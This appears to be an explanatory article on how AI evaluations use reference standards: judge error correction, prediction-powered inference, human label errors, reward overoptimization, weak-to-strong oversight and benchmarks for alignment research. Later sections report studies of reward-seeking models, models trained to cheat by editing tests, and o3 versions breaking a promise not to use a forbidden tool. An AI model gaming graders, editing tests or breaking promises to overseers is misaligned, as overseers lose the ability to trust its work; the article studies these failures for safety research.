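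| Evaluator | Request handled | Policy followed | Data decision | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's grader | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Change check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 68.0% | 58.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 67.1% | 59.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 59.9% | 67.3% | 6 | 11 |
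| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 46.0% | 55.7% | 0 | 40 |
| "Yes" to every question | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 11 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 mini passed nearly all of the 11 forbidden changes, whether or not its prompt included the policy. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. If it was counting mistakes that the agent had later corrected, it was applying a stricter standard than the annotators had agreed on.

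Answering "yes" every time matched the human labels on policy compliance better than any evaluator did. But each judge gave only one overall verdict per episode, which Im compared with all three human labels, so this result is weaker evidence against the judges than a comparison with separate verdicts would be. The human labels for policy compliance are also the least certain of the three. When Im kept only the labels that the annotators had independently agreed on, the main findings for the other two questions held, but the ranking of the evaluators on policy compliance changed. Both annotators worked for the same company, and one had designed the study, so outside annotators might have interpreted the policy differently.

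### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If the human labels are sound, an evaluator can use them to correct a model judge's errors. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), evaluators usually treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth instead, or apply rough fixes such as combining the results of several prompts.

A better correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge's observed pass rate includes good outputs that it passes correctly and bad ones that it passes by mistake:

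observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 70% of a model's outputs. The true rate is 0.5/0.7, or 71.4%, close to the observed rate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the same judge passes 30% of a weaker model's outputs, the true rate is 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%, less than half the observed rate.

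The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample labeled by both people and the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If the judge scored 1,000 outputs and the calibration set had 100 good and 100 bad ones, the interval for the 71.4% would run from about 64% to 80%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 67% to 73%. Having the judge score millions more outputs would barely narrow the wider interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 human labels.

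The correction works poorly for weak judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so a 3-point error in the observed rate becomes a 15-point error in the corrected rate.

A judge that misses most defects can greatly understate the defect rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that found only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If it caught a fifth of individual defects and never raised a false alarm, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 50%. A reported rate of zero would stay at zero after the same correction, so only human labels could rule out widespread defects of a kind the judge always misses.

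The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set as on everything else it scores. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges making this assumption for its own judge, whose error rates were estimated from 164 labeled pairs and had to hold for 65,704. The assumption is especially risky when comparing models. Suppose two models each produce good outputs 60% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on both, but a specificity of 0.8 on the first model and 0.6 on the second, perhaps because it favors outputs that resemble its own. It passes 62% of the first model's outputs and 70% of the second's. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.8 gives 60% and 71.4%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 11.4.

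### How many human labels a judge can save

*Prediction-powered inference* combines human labels and judge verdicts in another way. The evaluator takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of outputs, then adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a small sample. If the judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs, and on a sample of 200 people pass 72% and the judge passes 69%, the estimate is 70 + 3 = 73%. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

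estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

The estimate is again 73% with λ = 1 and 72% with λ = 0, which uses the human labels alone. The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight.

Prediction-powered inference needs a sample with about the same share of good outputs as the large set. Lee and colleagues show that its estimate is biased when the shares differ, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. For example, suppose 25% of the sample and 50% of the large set are good, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It passes 37.5% of the sample, which is 12.5 points too high, and 55% of the large set. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 subtracts those 12.5 points from 55% and gives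 42.5%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%.

That robustness makes the estimate less precise. An evaluator with a budget for 200 human labels could skip the judge and have people label 200 outputs of the model under test. At a true rate of 71.4%, the margin would be about 6 points either way, compared with 8 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone were more precise than any of the seven corrected judges they tested on Arena votes, although the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close to being worth using. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough to use.

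Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most half. An evaluator who would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The judge passes an answer if it matches the judge's own. It fails 18% of the model's answers, but half of those answers are correct. With the best choice of λ, 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts then give an estimate as precise as about 330 human labels alone. If the model and the judge make the same mistake on half of the questions that each gets wrong, the figure drops to about 250.

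Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were even smaller than the limit allows. The limit doesn't apply when a strong model judges a much weaker one. It matters most when a new model may be better than every available judge, which is also when developers most want to know how good the model is.

### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and add that people either don't disagree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements.

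Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and people approve 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The 70% is about what Wen and colleagues found for story questions after training on Arena votes. People then approve 80% of the answers. A perfect judge would pass 50%, but its sensitivity and specificity measured against the human labels are only 56% and 75%. The Rogan–Gladen formula therefore adjusts the judge's accurate 50% to 80%. Prediction-powered inference also gives 80%, and collecting more labels of the same kind only narrows the interval around 80% when the true figure is 50%.

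If the labels are ambiguous, there may be no single true rate to recover. Before Im's two annotators met, either could have counted a mistake as a policy violation even if the agent later fixed it. After they met, such mistakes were no longer supposed to count. The same episodes can have two compliance rates, and a corrected score will reflect whichever criterion the annotators applied. Forced choices have a similar effect. Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference normally treats a single human rating of each item as its gold label, so its estimates also omit whatever the annotator had to leave out.

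A calibration set is at least small enough to check. A developer who can't have doctors review 10,000 replies may be able to have them review 200, record every answer they consider reasonable, and discuss the cases where they disagree.

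## What alignment methods are compared against

A developer who has trained the same model with two alignment methods has to decide which version to keep, and the decision can depend on the reference standard. Suppose method A uses preference labels and method B rewards answers that match a key. The developer gives both versions 100 biology questions, checks the answers against an error-free key, and asks annotators which reply they prefer:

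| Who answered correctly | Questions | A preferred | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Only A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Only B | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 27 |

B answered 80 questions correctly according to the answer key and A answered 70, but annotators preferred A's reply in 73 of 100 comparisons. On eight questions, they chose A's wrong answer over B's right one. If they had picked the correct reply whenever only one was correct, A would still have won 66 comparisons, because its explanations are usually clearer.

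The developer therefore has to decide how much a clear explanation is worth. On the 60 questions that both versions got right, A gave the better explanation 36 more times than B did, but B got 10 more questions right overall. If nothing else matters, B is the better method only if one more correct answer is worth more than 3.6 better explanations. That is probably true for questions about drug doses, but it may be false for a tutor whose students can look up the answers.

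### Win rates

A win rate is a valid measure only if the judges care about the right quality and can recognize it. It also applies only to one opponent and one set of prompts, so method A's 73% win rate against method B doesn't show how A would do against a third method.

Comparisons of methods can also be circular. If a developer trains on GPT-4's preferences and then uses GPT-4 as the judge, the method that best fits those preferences has an advantage, whether or not people share them. The same problem can arise when the people who label the training data also judge the outputs. InstructGPT's second group of contractors, who had labeled none of the training data, partly guarded against this, though they could still share the first group's biases.

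### A reward model in place of people

Tracking a model's quality throughout training would require human labels at every stage, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimized a language model to score highly on a proxy.

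As they optimized harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They call this *overoptimization*. One of their two methods was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* replies and the proxy picks one. For this method, they found:

gold score gained = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen replies are from what the model would normally write. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 replies. Choosing from 60,000 replies lowers the gain to 1.16, because the reply with the highest proxy score is increasingly likely to be one that the proxy overrates.

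Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. That is strong evidence that the formula describes these reward models, but it is less certain that it describes people. Fatigue and changes of mind don't affect the gold model's scores, and the gold model has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. If the original annotators favored confident errors, the gold model may have learned to favor them too, and an increase in those errors would then count as an improvement.

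Researchers still use this design. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When the amount of data limits the gain, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*, which raises the gain by only about 41%. The formula fit their results very well, even when they added random errors to the labels. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but doesn't remove a bias in the gold model, because this experiment treats the gold model's preferences as the truth. Aouad and colleagues call their setup "real-world annotation", although a model did all the annotating.

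### Answers hidden from the supervisor

Experimenters can also use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the model's supervisor. This simulates *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI on tasks where, as UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* puts it, expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation.

In a typical debate experiment, two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge can't read. The judge chooses an answer, and the experimenters check it against the answer key. The judge's accuracy is different from a debater's win rate, which can rise without the judge becoming more accurate. Suppose training makes a debater so persuasive that it wins 70% of its debates, whichever answer it defends. The judge is then right 70% of the time when this debater defends the correct answer and 30% of the time when it defends the wrong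 one. If it defends each equally often, the judge's accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

In *weak-to-strong* experiments, the supervisor is a smaller model. Burns and colleagues introduced the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out its three steps. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, which makes it the weak supervisor. They then train a large model on labels that the supervisor produces, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the ceiling, the score it could have reached with perfect supervision. The result is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

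PGR = (trained model − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the trained model 78% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the trained model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Because PGR is a ratio, errors in the key can leave it unchanged or push it in either direction. The table keeps the three models' accuracy on sound questions the same and makes a tenth of the key wrong:

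| Answers to the flawed tenth | Supervisor | Trained model | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flawed questions | 60% | 78% | 90% | 0.60 |
| No model matches the key | 54% | 70.2% | 81% | 0.60 |
| Supervisor and trained model match half | 59% | 75.2% | 81% | 0.74 |
| Only the ceiling model matches half | 54% | 70.2% | 86% | 0.51 |

PGR could rise to 0.74 if the supervisor makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key and the trained model copies them, so the method looks better because it passes on errors. PGR can fall if the ceiling model learns a pattern in the key's errors that the small supervisor is too weak to pick up. PGR is also unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 85% and a ceiling of 90%, a one-point change in the trained model's accuracy changes PGR by 0.2.

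Burns and colleagues studied how far large models imitate their supervisors' mistakes. They also changed the training to reinforce the large model's confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their datasets. More recently, AI agents have done some of this research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat dataset after 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000. Their method was therefore almost as good as training on the dataset's own labels. If those labels record people's preferences, the 0.97 measures how well the method recovers those preferences, including any mistaken ones.

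### Behavior that researchers planted

Annotators can't answer some questions about a model from its outputs alone. A *reward-seeking* model does what it believes its grader will reward, while an aligned model does what its developers intend. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. For this reason, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested their method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on models whose goals they had planted.

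Researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, they told the model to act for that authority, kept the cases where it did, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own goal. They then trained the copy on the edited cases.

To measure what a model cares about, Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs by training it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one version, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measurement is:

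gap = share of comprehensions if the grader prefers them − share if users prefer them

For the model trained to please the grader, the gap was 81 percentage points.

An earlier form of the test used documents about only one authority, and it failed because each model changed its behavior by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The reasoning of the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership showed why. When the documents described EU law as favoring comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must want them too. The strongest reason to plant the answer is that Højmark and colleagues could easily have taken these results at face value if they had not known the models' goals.

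The final test identified all three planted goals on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and separate checks had shown that the user-pleasing goal was the weakest of the three. Their explanation is plausible, especially since training did move the model toward users. But if researchers can explain a mismatch by doubting the planted goal, they did not fully know the right answer. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that their training may have planted surface habits instead of deep preferences.

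Two models trained by another organization, Redwood Research, provide a more independent check. Redwood's training on coding tasks had taught them to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

Højmark and colleagues also tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then faced a coding task that tempted it to do so. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The record shows whether the model used the tool, so nobody had to judge quality.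 The explanation is uncertain because it assumes that the documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader and little else. The trend also comes from a single training run.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The measure of success on each benchmark was:

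share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training, and the ceiling is a perfect score. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is similar, but its ceiling is the score of a model trained on correct labels. With a perfect score as the ceiling, errors in the answer key affect the model's score but not the ceiling. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's items are flawed and the model fails all of them. If it improves from 50% to 100% on the sound items, its overall score rises from 45% to 90%, which closes only 82% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

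Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method that does poorly on any one benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, while an ordinary average would give it 57%. In another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking.

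That version also states that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The other version says "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and model judges scored some of the outputs. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and required their labels to be correct. But even if 25 randomly chosen labels are all correct, up to about 11% of the benchmark's labels could be wrong.

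The researchers guarded well against methods that only raise the scores the agents could see. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The selected methods nearly always did better in audits too, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios and rated the model's worst behavior. This is good evidence that behavior improved beyond the original benchmarks, although the audits depend on how one model rates bad behavior.

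The evidence that the methods preserved other abilities is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if its confidence interval on a test of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed because, with only 200 prompts, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

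The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from the results. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result does show how useful a reference standard is when an agent can consult it repeatedly during research.

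### Research proposals without an answer key

Much safety research has no benchmark to consult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals is better. They write that for this task "we have to use human judgment as ground truth". Ten AI safety researchers gave scores from 1 to 5 to proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. Each gold label is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

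Other researchers' scores matched these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

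The 77% measures an expert's agreement with one other expert, although Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of expert accuracy. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors. If *p* is the probability that a researcher is right, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77, which gives *p* = 0.87. A perfect judge would then match only 87% of the labels, and a model that matches 60% would be right about 64% of the time. If the researchers share a mistaken idea of what makes safety research useful, a better judge could score lower than they do.

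That is unlikely to explain the models' low scores. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed in the guidelines not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals both answered the same question.

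The labels also cover only the cases that seemed clearest to one researcher. Before discussion, researchers agreed on 53% of preferences, about what guessing would produce. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from disagreement about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. More time might have helped with some of these. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

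### Do results carry over to tasks nobody can check?

Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents that beat experienced researchers' ideas on measurable failures, but its score on TASTE was within the range expected from guessing. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that an agent with a benchmark can use trial and error instead of judgement. It doesn't need to know which of 150 methods is best if it can test them all. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not generalize to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

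Experiments with hidden answers seem to offer better evidence, because the supervisor can't tell which answers are right. A training method that works on many tasks under those conditions might also work on tasks that have no key. However, the researchers still use the key to choose between methods. Anthropic's agents spent 800 hours raising PGR, which nobody can calculate without correct answers. The agents could apply the finished method to a task without a key, but they couldn't repeat the search there or find out whether the method had stopped working.

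In image recognition experiments, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR was high when the supervisor was almost as good as the ceiling model and fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. People supervising a system far more capable than themselves would face a gap near the largest tested, or larger.

Reward-seeking could also make good results on checkable tasks misleading. A model that keeps its promises because it expects a grader to reward honesty may pass every test with a known answer. The late version of o3 shows how much such behavior can depend on the model's beliefs about its grader, and those beliefs may differ when nobody can check its work.

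In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. People can accept an agent's unintentional mistakes if their own judgement is flawed and they have nothing else to check the work against.

For some tasks, researchers could check the outcomes directly. For example, they could carry out the proposals in TASTE and see which produced useful results, which would settle many of the disagreements about whether a technique would work. The human-written proposals behind the benchmark allow for four months of work and up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, carrying out all 50 proposals could cost $3 million in computing alone, and people would still have to judge which results were useful.
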